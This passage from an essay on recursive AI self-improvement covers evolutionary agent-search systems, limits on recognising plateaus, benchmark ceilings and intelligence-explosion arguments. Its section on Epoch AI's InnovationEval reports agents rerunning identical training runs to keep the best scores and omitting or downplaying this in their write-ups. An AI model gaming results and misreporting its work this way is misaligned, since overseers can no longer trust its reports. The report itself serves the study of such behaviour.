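| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change made all later changes harder, and the system gained almost nothing. The line of agents that led to the winner twice got worse before it got better, and a system that always extended its best agent could not have followed that path.

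Self-improvement mattered less. The score rose by 30 points with the full system and by 19 when the original agent made every change, so most of the gain did not depend on the agent becoming better at improving agents.

Some of the gain was luck, because the highest scorer among many agents is likely to have been lucky on the test tasks. The winner scored 30.7% on all of Polyglot, down from 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search. But the improvements were not specific to the test. The best SWE-bench agent also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, raising the scores of two other language models by only about one point.

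The proposals in this system are guided, although many of them fail. About half of the new agents could still edit code, whereas random changes to the text would have broken nearly all of them. A score out of 200 holds less than eight bits of information, so 80 scores supplied at most 640 bits, or about 80 characters of text. The changes that led to the winning agent fill more than a dozen pages, so nearly all of their detail must have come from the language models, which had learned from human code, and from the test logs that they read.

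The system cannot rewrite the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests, so people still control how it searches and what counts as an improvement.

### Better choices of parents and changes

An AI agent that programs well is not necessarily good at producing better agents. The Huxley–Gödel Machine, by Wang and colleagues, therefore judges each potential parent by its descendants' results as well as its own. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method counts the tasks that an agent and all its descendants have solved and failed. It then draws a random number for each agent, usually close to the group's success rate but more variable when there are few results, and creates a new agent from the one with the highest number.

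Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 100, while agent B solves 25 of 60 and its descendants solve 70 of 100. A has the higher score, but the Huxley machine will almost always extend B, because B and its descendants together solved 59% of their tasks, compared with 31% for A and its descendants.

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true long-term value of each line of descendants could do whatever the original Gödel machine does. The Huxley machine can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested, so it still learns which lines are good by trial and error.

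Liu and colleagues' system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, improves the choice of changes. The Darwin and Huxley machines base each change on one failed task. The Mendel machine can also compare two of an agent's attempts, or two agents' attempts at the same task. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of an agent, one of which is faulty. Changing one of the five at random has a one-in-five chance of reaching the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and uses only two of those parts, choosing between those two raises the chance to one in two.

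Using the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Mendel machine raised its Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the program around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the Mendel machine's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks as 78.3%, compared with 56.7% for the Huxley machine, a difference of 13 tasks. These scores don't show which search method is better, because the systems used different language models.

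### What an outside test contributes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies a similar method to algorithms. People provide a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. Gemini language models read some of the best earlier programs and their scores, and propose changes. AlphaEvolve runs the changed programs, scores them, and stores them for later rounds.

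AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. Applying this method repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, well above the 2.25 that OpenAI reached in 2026. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of its own language models. It made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

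Google DeepMind removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested it on two mathematical tasks. Results were worse without repeated rounds of selection, without background information in the instructions, or with only a small language model. The system therefore benefited both from keeping what worked and from making better proposals.

The scoring program was essential to this. A language model can propose a wrong method for multiplying matrices as easily as a right one, but a short calculation exposes the mistake. Systems without such a test do much worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review experiments in which language models criticised and revised their own answers. The gains ended after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the models often made their reasoning worse.

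*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to extend the method to tasks with no fixed test, such as writing papers and proofs, by improving the evaluators together with the agents they score. The scoring standard stays the same during each stage of the search but can change between stages. On coding tasks, which already have a test, the evaluator provides an additional signal. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a reviewing agent judges the work on each Polyglot task before the system runs the full evaluation. With this extra signal, the Red Queen machine outperformed a version of the Huxley machine on two coding benchmarks.

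When a task has no fixed test, a higher score could mean that the agent has improved or that it has learned what its evaluator rewards. If the evaluator changes, scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Shortly before joining OpenAI, the computer scientist Zitong Yang told Schlak (2026), in an interview for *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, that verification is "the real gap" on the way to autonomous self-improvement. Yang argues that the process may stop after the first round if an AI cannot tell whether its latest change was good or bad.

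## Whether a plateau can be recognised

With a reliable test, a self-improving system can recognise a good change when it tries one, but the test doesn't show how long to keep looking when every change fails. A plateau is a stretch of search in which no improvement turns up, whether or not one exists. A system that has tried several billion rewrites without success is on a plateau, and it needs to determine whether any improvements remain to be found.

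### Guesses that settle without a signal

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied what a program can compute if it is allowed to revise its answers. A quantity f(x) is limit-computable if some program g produces an endless series of guesses, g(x, 1), g(x, 2), g(x, 3) and so on, that all equal f(x) from some point on. The program doesn't have to indicate when it has reached that point.

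The halting problem is limit-computable. To find out whether a program p halts, we guess "never halts", run p, and change the guess to "halts" if p stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But as long as it is "never halts", we can't tell whether it is final. Kolmogorov complexity is limit-computable too, but the guess may change more often, up to about a million times for a million-bit string.

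Gold later applied the idea to learning, and Legg's definition of learning a sequence, in which the errors stop at an unknown point, descends from that work. Legg also describes a program that lists the valid predictors shorter than n bits, given only how many there are. The program tests candidates on longer and longer strings. Its list eventually becomes exactly right and stays right, but it looks no different when that happens.

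A self-improving system usually looks for a program that is right on infinitely many inputs. Suppose it has a slow correct program and is looking for the shortest one, with a fixed time limit for each input. It can always guess the shortest program that has not yet failed. Only finitely many programs are shorter than the one it has, and every wrong one eventually fails on some input, so the guesses settle on the right program. Without a time limit, the system might permanently adopt a wrong program, because a program that runs forever on a single input never gives a wrong answer there.

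### Why no waiting rule is safe

The practical response to a plateau is to wait for a while and then stop, for example after ten times the longest previous wait between improvements. The search for the shortest program that prints a string x proves that no such rule is safe in general.

Suppose there were a safe rule W. It reads the whole history of the search and computes a number of further rounds. If any shorter program for x exists, the search will find one within that many rounds. We could then compute the Kolmogorov complexity of x as follows:

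1. Start with a program that contains x and prints it.
2. Use W to compute a number of rounds, and search for that long.
3. If a shorter program turns up, make it the new record and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop and output the length of the record.

Each return to step 2 shortens the record by at least one bit, so the procedure always finishes. If W is safe, the final record is the shortest program for x. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so W must stop too early on some strings. It must do so on infinitely many, because otherwise we could correct it with a table of exceptions.

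The proof does not depend on how W works. It applies to a rule that fits a curve to past gains and to one that prompts a language model to decide whether to continue, since a program can do both.

A more cautious rule might never stop the search too early but sometimes let it run forever. Chaitin's argument about elegant programs shows that such a rule can stop only on strings whose complexity is at most slightly greater than the rule's own length. If it stopped on a much more complex string, a program only slightly longer than the rule could find and print that string, which contradicts the string's complexity. For most working software, the rule would therefore never stop.

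### How long the wait can be

The waits in these proofs are related to the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and BB(5) is 47,176,870. BB(6) is greater than a power tower of fifteen tens.

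BB grows faster than any computable function. If we could compute an upper limit on BB(n), we could find out whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for that many steps.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. Nobody found a longer-running one that halts, and in 2024 a group of volunteers proved that none exists. The 35 years without a new record were evidence of this, but not proof. The volunteers had to prove that each of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines either halts within that number of steps or runs forever.

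We can measure programs in bits instead of states. Let B(n) be the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits. If the shortest known program for a string has n bits, and we have run every shorter program for B(n) steps, we can stop searching, because any that are still running will never halt.

To be sure of finding the shortest program for every n-bit string, a search must run each program for longer than any halting program of up to slightly less than n bits takes to finish. Suppose that t steps per program are enough. Given t and n, a short program could run the search that far and print the first n-bit string for which it found no program shorter than n bits. Such a string exists, because there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than there are n-bit strings. Printing it takes a program of at least n bits, so specifying t must take nearly n bits. The same is true of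 every number larger than t, since a longer search would work just as well. But we can specify the running time of any halting program by giving the program and a few lines that count its steps. If the program is at least slightly shorter than n bits, this description is too short to specify t or any larger number, so the program must halt in fewer than t steps.

This result concerns the slowest strings of each length. For a record of coin tosses, the program that contains the record is almost certainly within a few bits of the shortest, so the search can barely improve on it from the start. The proof gives no reason to expect the search to take anything like B(n) steps for the text of a useful program, and no way to show that it doesn't.

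### Real machines are finite

An engineer could object that theorems about unlimited running time are irrelevant because no real machine runs forever. Suppose we allow only programs of up to 300 bits, stop each one after a billion steps, and score it on a fixed list of inputs. At least one of these programs has the best score, and we can find it by testing them all. The waiting rule is then to stop once every program has been tested.

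The objection is correct, but the list is too long to test. There are about 10⁹⁰ programs of 300 bits, which is the length of about 38 characters of text. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ of them a second would need 10⁷² seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

A finite version of Turing's proof also limits the shortcuts. Suppose a program H correctly predicts, for every program up to a megabyte long, whether it will finish within a trillion steps, and H itself never takes more than half a trillion. A program D can then run H on D's own text and do the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so D must be over the size limit. D is only slightly longer than H, so H must be about a megabyte long or longer. A fast predictor that is always right must therefore be about as large as the largest programs it judges, and a self-improving system whose successors can be larger than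 itself cannot contain one.

As with Rice's theorem, H might still be right about almost every program anyone would write. How much a long run of failures proves also depends on how common improvements are. A system that has tested 10²⁰ programs at random has covered only one part in 10⁷⁰ of the list, but it would almost certainly have found an improvement if one program in a billion were better.

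### Estimating what the search has missed

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a system draws 1,000 candidate rewrites at random and finds ten improvements of six kinds. Three kinds turned up once, two turned up twice, and one turned up three times. To estimate the chance that the next candidate is a new kind of improvement, the Good–Turing method divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of candidates, which gives 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%.

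This works because a candidate would be new to the other 999 only if it were the sole example of its kind, which is true of three of the 1,000. If the candidates were drawn in random order, the chance that the last one was new was therefore 3 in 1,000. The chance for the next draw is almost the same, because it is compared with 1,000 candidates instead of 999.

In 1956 Good and George Toulmin extended the method to a longer search. If the system draws another 1,000 candidates, the expected number of new kinds is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. In the example, that is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. The estimate is reasonable up to about twice the original sample. Beyond that, the terms grow quickly, and small chance variations in the counts dominate the result. Even the 0.3% is rough, since chance could easily have produced one or six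 single finds instead of three.

The calculation is simpler when no candidate has worked. If one rewrite in a billion were an improvement, three billion failures in a row would have a probability of about 5%, so that many failures are fairly strong evidence that the rate is lower. It may still be worth continuing, because even at half that rate, a system that tests a billion rewrites a day would find an improvement every two days on average. The rate also doesn't show how large the next improvement would be, and it could save 1% of the running time or 99%.

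### What happens when the searcher changes

These estimates assume that future candidates come from the same source as past ones. Suppose a system proposes only changes to single lines of code. It will never replace a slow sorting method with a fast one, because that takes twenty new lines. After many failures, the Good–Turing estimate of its chance of finding anything new will be close to zero, which is correct for this system. If it then learns to rewrite whole functions, that chance could immediately rise to 10%, and the earlier estimate would no longer apply.

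This is a serious problem for recursive self-improvement because the system is supposed to change how it searches. It can start a new count after each change, but then it has little data about its current version. It could also reserve a fixed share of its tests for proposals from an old, unchanged version, but that would give reliable statistics only about the old version, which matters least.

Extending a curve of past gains is no safer, because different curves can fit the same gains well and predict different future ones. Suppose the first three rewrites save 10, 5 and 3 seconds a day. If each gain is about half the one before, all future gains together will save only a few more seconds. If the nth gain is about 10 ÷ n seconds, which fits the three numbers just as well, the total will grow until there is no time left to save.

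### The history of matrix multiplication

The history of matrix multiplication shows how such forecasts would have done. The table lists some of the record-low exponents since Strassen's first fast method, with the number of steps each implies for matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors.

| Year | Lowest known exponent | Steps for n = 1 million, in trillions |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | 70,000 |
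| 1978 | 2.796 | 60,000 |
| 1981 | 2.522 | 1,400 |
| 1986 | 2.479 | 750 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 179 |
| 2010 | 2.3737 | 175 |
| 2014 | 2.3729 | 173 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 169 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 |

Nobody improved on Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 record for twenty years. The longest previous wait was nine years, from 1969 to 1978. A researcher whose rule was to give up after twice the longest previous wait would have stopped in 2008, two years before Andrew Stothers found the next improvement.

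Someone who started again in 2010 would have seen a series of ever smaller gains, which looked like a curve approaching its limit. From 1990 to 2024, the exponent fell by about 0.004 in total. Then in October 2026, OpenAI's result lowered it by 0.12, about 29 times as much as in those 34 years.

Theorists already had evidence that the method had reached its limit before the task had. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the approach behind every record from 1990 to 2014 could never reach an exponent of 2.3725. They also proved that a wide class of variations could never reach 2.3078, so that class cannot reach 2.25 either. The theorem correctly implied that more work on the same approach would achieve almost nothing, but it didn't establish how much a new approach could achieve. The records after 2022 came from changing the approach.

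Experts tried for decades to beat the Busy Beaver record of 1989 and the matrix multiplication record of 1990, and made little or no progress. The Busy Beaver record was final, but the matrix multiplication record could still be improved. Nobody could have told from the length of the wait which record was final. Only a matching lower bound can show that a matrix multiplication exponent is final.

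### Self-improvement loops that flatten

Plateaus in AI systems usually arrive much sooner. Loops in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers, such as the 2023 method Self-Refine, improve little after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues review other experiments that suggest two reasons. Models often fail to correct a mistake even when someone points out where it is, and a model that misjudges its answer can become more likely to keep the error.

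In such a loop, the same model produces the answers and the criticism, and no outside information enters. The plateau therefore shows that this loop can no longer improve the answers, but it is weak evidence that they cannot get better. A stronger model or an outside test often improves them immediately. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for about two weeks with a fixed language model because each new agent had to attempt real programming tasks.

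Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper explanation, based on an argument John von Neumann made in the 1940s. He argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that language models have a similar threshold, and that a model needs a sufficiently complete description of its own workings to cross it. The early plateaus are only weak evidence for this, because a loop that receives no new information would probably plateau on either side of the threshold.

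Some loops also get worse. If developers train each new model on text from the last one, rare kinds of text disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's answers use an unusual method, and its successor learns from 100 of those answers. The chance that none of the 100 uses the method is 37%. In that case, the successor may never learn it, and neither may later models trained only on the successor's output. Zhang and colleagues point out that this could happen even to a system that understood itself perfectly. The loop stalls because its data has become less varied, so adding fresh human text would help more than a better search method.

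### Tests with a ceiling

A system can also seem to stop improving because the test has no harder questions. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has run into this problem. It gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it is expected to complete half the time. The probability that an agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t is

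p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. To locate h, it needs tasks on which the agent often fails. If the agent completes nearly everything, many different values of h fit the data about equally well.

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, this was no longer enough to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. The model's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model could complete nearly all the tasks.

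METR (2026) showed in March how unstable such an estimate is. When its analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The model's failures on a few very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. Excluding the tasks METR had published lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, and by May METR had labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

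On that collection, a model with a horizon of 100 hours would have looked much like one with a horizon of 30. METR then wrote harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, although their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Only the old test had reached its limit. Replacing it is expensive, because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

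The scale can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system that improved at a constant rate would seem to improve quickly until its horizon reached 30 minutes, and then slow down.

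METR declines to estimate where the horizon will level off. An S-shaped curve looks exponential early on, so tiny differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

A ceiling on one test can also hide how much remains to be done elsewhere. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but complete only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and fail about 75% of complex coding tasks in another area. Judgement is even harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.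 If researchers had recorded only whether each design was useful, they would have seen a flat line at zero and missed the improvement.

### Gains that were only noise

A system can also be on a plateau and report that it is still improving. In *InnovationEval*, an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, agents had to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI chose a task for which a recent paper already had an improvement, a training method that has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The two main agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

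*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the published method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported better results than their work justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

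Repeating runs like this can produce apparent progress for as long as the runs continue. Suppose the scores of a single unchanged method vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A chart of the best score so far would keep rising, more and more slowly, as it would in a real but difficult search. The remedy is to rerun the winning version several times with new random numbers and count only those results, which removes most of any gain that came from luck and keeps any real improvement.

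The experiment also produced the opposite error. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in its training data, tried to implement the published method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Its tests suggested that the method didn't help, but the improvement was real, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by implementing part of the same method. So a system can also plateau because it has found the right idea but implemented it badly.

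AI research as a whole shows no plateau at present. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to this summary, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Steady progress is no better a guide than a plateau to where the limit lies. For example, the matrix multiplication exponent fell quickly until 1990 and then barely moved for decades.

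### Telling the causes apart

When a system stops improving, its search method may be unable to find a better program, its test may be unable to detect one, or no better program may exist for the task. These three causes look the same on a chart of scores, but different observations reveal each one.

| What has run out | Observation that would reveal it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Systems with equal scores on the old test get different scores on a harder one | METR's tasks before November 2026 |
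| The search method | A different searcher finds improvements that pass the same test | Matrix multiplication from 1990 to 2026 |
| The task | A proof that no better program exists, or a complete search within fixed limits | The five-state Busy Beaver |

When a system's score plateaus, the test is usually the easiest possible cause to check. If the system answers 98% of the questions correctly and the other 2% turn out to contain mistakes, its score can't rise any further even if the system improves. Testing it on new questions will show whether it has improved.

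Programmers can test the search method by hiding improvements they already know about. They might take 20 known optimisations out of a program and count how many the system puts back. If it recovers 18, it has probably found most improvements of that kind, and a long plateau afterwards is some evidence that few remain. The plateau is much weaker evidence if the system recovers only two. Epoch AI's experiment was a test of this sort with one hidden improvement, which neither agent found. The method can't measure how well a system would find kinds of improvement that no person has thought of, since nobody can hide those.

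Such checks can never prove that no better program exists. One success would reveal a better program, but after any number of failures the next searcher might still find one. A company can still decide to stop by comparing the cost of another month's search with the expected gain. It needs only a rough estimate of the odds to do this, and stopping can be sensible even if a program a thousand times faster exists.

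## What the theorems imply for arguments about AI takeoff

In 1965 I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". He argued that a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. Both believers and sceptics have since appealed to theorems about computation. Some believers argue that runaway improvement is possible because some tasks have no best program. Some sceptics argue that a takeoff is impossible because nobody can certify improvements, because the important problems are too hard, or because a system that learns from its own output degrades.

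### Endless gains with a limited total

Blum proved that improvements on some tasks never end, but an endless series of improvements can still have a limited total. Suppose one system's nth improvement multiplies its speed by 1 + 1/n, so the first doubles it, the second adds 50% and the third adds 33%. Another system's nth improvement multiplies its speed by 1 + 1/2ⁿ, so the first three add 50%, 25% and 12.5%. Both systems keep improving forever, but the first system's speed grows without limit, while the second never reaches 2.4 times its starting speed.

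| Improvements made | Total speedup with factors 1 + 1/n | Total speedup with factors 1 + 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.382 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.384 |

The first total has no limit, because 2/1 × 3/2 × 4/3 × ... × (n + 1)/n equals n + 1. The second total never exceeds about 2.4. Even the first system takes off only if its improvements come quickly. At one improvement a year, it would take about a thousand years to become a thousand times faster.

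The gains in Blum's theorem are far larger than these, but they may begin only on enormous inputs, and a closed system can reach only some of them. The existence of a best program for a task doesn't rule out a takeoff either, because that program could be a million times faster than the one now in use.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful argument. As Yampolskiy describes it, if each AI can design a slightly more capable one, after enough generations the result is superintelligent. The argument needs a premise Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a version in which an increase in a system's intelligence gives an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If every generation is 10% better than the last, a hundred generations multiply ability by almost 14,000. Without the premise, the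 gains could shrink as they do in the last column of the table. No theorem about algorithms proves or refutes the proportionality thesis.

### Improving without certainty

According to the argument from certification, a system must verify its rewrites to keep improving, but no certifier accepts every improvement and rejects everything else. A forum post, *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, replies that a self-improving system needs to analyse only the programs it is working on. It can answer "don't know" about the others and try a different approach, and it may not need to prove anything. Evolution produced human intelligence without proofs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on programming tasks by testing its rewrites.

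A test for choosing rewrites can make many mistakes and still allow rapid progress. Suppose that 90% of the rewrites a system adopts make it 10% better and the other 10% make it 10% worse. On average, its ability grows by about 8% per rewrite, and after a hundred rewrites it is typically more than 1,800 times as capable.

Undetected faults are a more serious problem. Yampolskiy suggests that bugs with no visible effect could accumulate over generations until the system misjudges its successors or breaks down. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a permanent fault that no test detects, a thousand rewrites have a 63% chance of introducing at least one. The impossibility of perfect certification therefore casts more doubt on whether a rapidly changing system will remain reliable than on whether it can change rapidly.

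### Hard problems and shrinking gains

The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that a takeoff is unlikely because most interesting problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. Suppose the work needed to design a mind increases with the square of that mind's ability, and the work a designer can do in a fixed period is proportional to the designer's own ability. An AI twice as able as the team that built it can do twice the work, but doubling the work multiplies the ability of the result by only √2, or about 1.41. In the first version of the essay, Naam concluded that the AI could design a successor only about 71% as able as itself, because 1.41 is 71% of 2.

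That calculation assumes that a team with an ability of 1 designs a mind with an ability of 1, but Naam's team had designed one with an ability of 2. In the updated essay, which corrects this, the AI with an ability of 2 can design one with an ability of 2 × √2, or 2.83, a gain of 41%. The next generation reaches 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the one after that 3.67, a gain of 9%. The series approaches 4 but never reaches it, so self-improvement at most doubles the first AI's ability.

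The ceiling depends heavily on the square law. If the work increased with ability to the power of 1.1 instead of 2, the same calculation would give a ceiling of 2,048 times the team's ability. Naam concedes that a takeoff could happen if difficulty grew almost linearly, but gives no measurement of how it grows. Protein folding and computational chemistry are only analogies for designing a mind.

Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could always get a successor as able as itself by making a copy. A more general objection is that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed. Under the same square law, the AI with an ability of 2 could work for two periods and design a successor with an ability of 4. That successor would need four periods to design one with an ability of 8, which would need eight periods to design one with an ability of 16. Ability would then have no ceiling,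 although each doubling would take twice as long as the last. If the hardware also doubled with each generation, every doubling would take the same time.

Gwern also rejects the inference that AI must be weak because some problems are hard. Hardness theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, but approximate answers or solutions to easier cases are often enough. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest tour of a set of cities, but in 2007 researchers found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Conversely, OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 made 3-SAT easier in theory without speeding up any practical solver.

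Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculated from chess ratings that the 2016 version of the program Komodo would have won about 94% of its games against the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. An intelligence explosion that stopped well above human ability would still matter. These objections defeat the claim that hardness theorems rule out a takeoff, but they do not show that one will happen.

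### Learning only from its own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a series of models that learn partly from their predecessors' output. Let P be the distribution of real data, meaning how often each kind of text occurs, and let Q_t be the distribution that model t produces. If a share α_t of the training data comes from outside, the next model learns from the mixture

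α_t·P + (1 − α_t)·Q_t.

If each model could learn this mixture perfectly, any constant outside share would be enough. With a share of 10%, each round would remove a tenth of the remaining difference from P, leaving less than 1% of the original difference after 44 rounds.

Real models learn from limited samples, so rare kinds of text can disappear and random errors can add up. Suppose each round of training moves a model's average by about one unit in a random direction. Without outside data, the typical error is 10 units after 100 rounds and 100 units after 10,000. If a tenth of the data in each round comes from outside, the typical error levels off at about 2.3 units, because the outside data pulls the average back each time.

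Zenil argues that as self-improvement becomes more autonomous, the share of outside data approaches zero, which leads to decay. But Zenil counts the results of experiments, simulations and independent checks as outside data. An AI that runs its own experiments therefore still receives information from the world, even if it needs no help from people. Zenil exempts systems with a lasting outside signal and calls the result "conditional rather than universal".

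The outside share of the data can also approach zero while the amount of real data grows. This would happen if a company collected a million new real examples every round while its models generated twice as many artificial ones as in the round before. The drift calculation also assumes that the random errors stay the same size. If each round used four times as much data as the last, the errors would halve each time, and the total drift would typically stay near one unit.

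The argument is stronger for open-ended work, which has no perfect test. Zenil warns that a model trained to judge answers can decay in the same way as the model it judges, and that a system may exploit a simple fixed measure. These are good reasons to expect slower progress on such tasks, but they don't prove that progress will stop.

According to Zenil, a system without new data can search for short programs that explain the data it already has, instead of imitating its own output. For example, a system given the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 could find the program "print the even numbers", which also produces 10 and 12. The theorem therefore limits learning by imitating one's own output, not self-improvement in general.

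### The growth equation

None of these arguments gives the speed of a takeoff. Many models of it start from the equation

dA/dt = k·Aʳ,

where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it increases, and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is greater than 1, the doublings become so short that A reaches infinity at a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. The table shows capability when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

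| r | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces r to quantities that economists try to measure. In a model by the economist Charles Jones, progress depends on the amount of research labour L:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Now suppose that AI does all the research and A measures how efficiently its software uses computing power. The labour available is then C·A, where C is the amount of computing power. If C stays fixed, substituting this into Jones's equation gives

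r = 1 + λ − β.

Progress therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. With β = 0.9, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes the same division in terms of returns to software research, and calls the outcome above the threshold a "software singularity" and the outcome below it a "software fizzle".

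No theorem about best programs gives the value of λ or β. Researchers have to estimate both from the history of technology, and a modest error can put r on the wrong side of 1. If more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips, C grows with A and r is higher than the formula gives.

In 2013, Yudkowsky described the problem as measuring the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power an AI gains by using what it has to improve itself. He described three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", useful results grow only with the logarithm of the work, so reinvesting them adds almost nothing. For example, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of results, and reinvesting those raises the next yield only to 6.915. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that already grows exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", AI improves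 much faster than human civilisation did, because people could never use their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

That last point also answers an argument Naam makes about companies. Intel used tens of thousands of people and its own computers to design better chips, but the time its chips took to double in power stayed roughly constant. But Intel's engineers did not think twice as fast whenever the chips became twice as fast, whereas AI researchers running on those chips might.

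### How short the cycle can become

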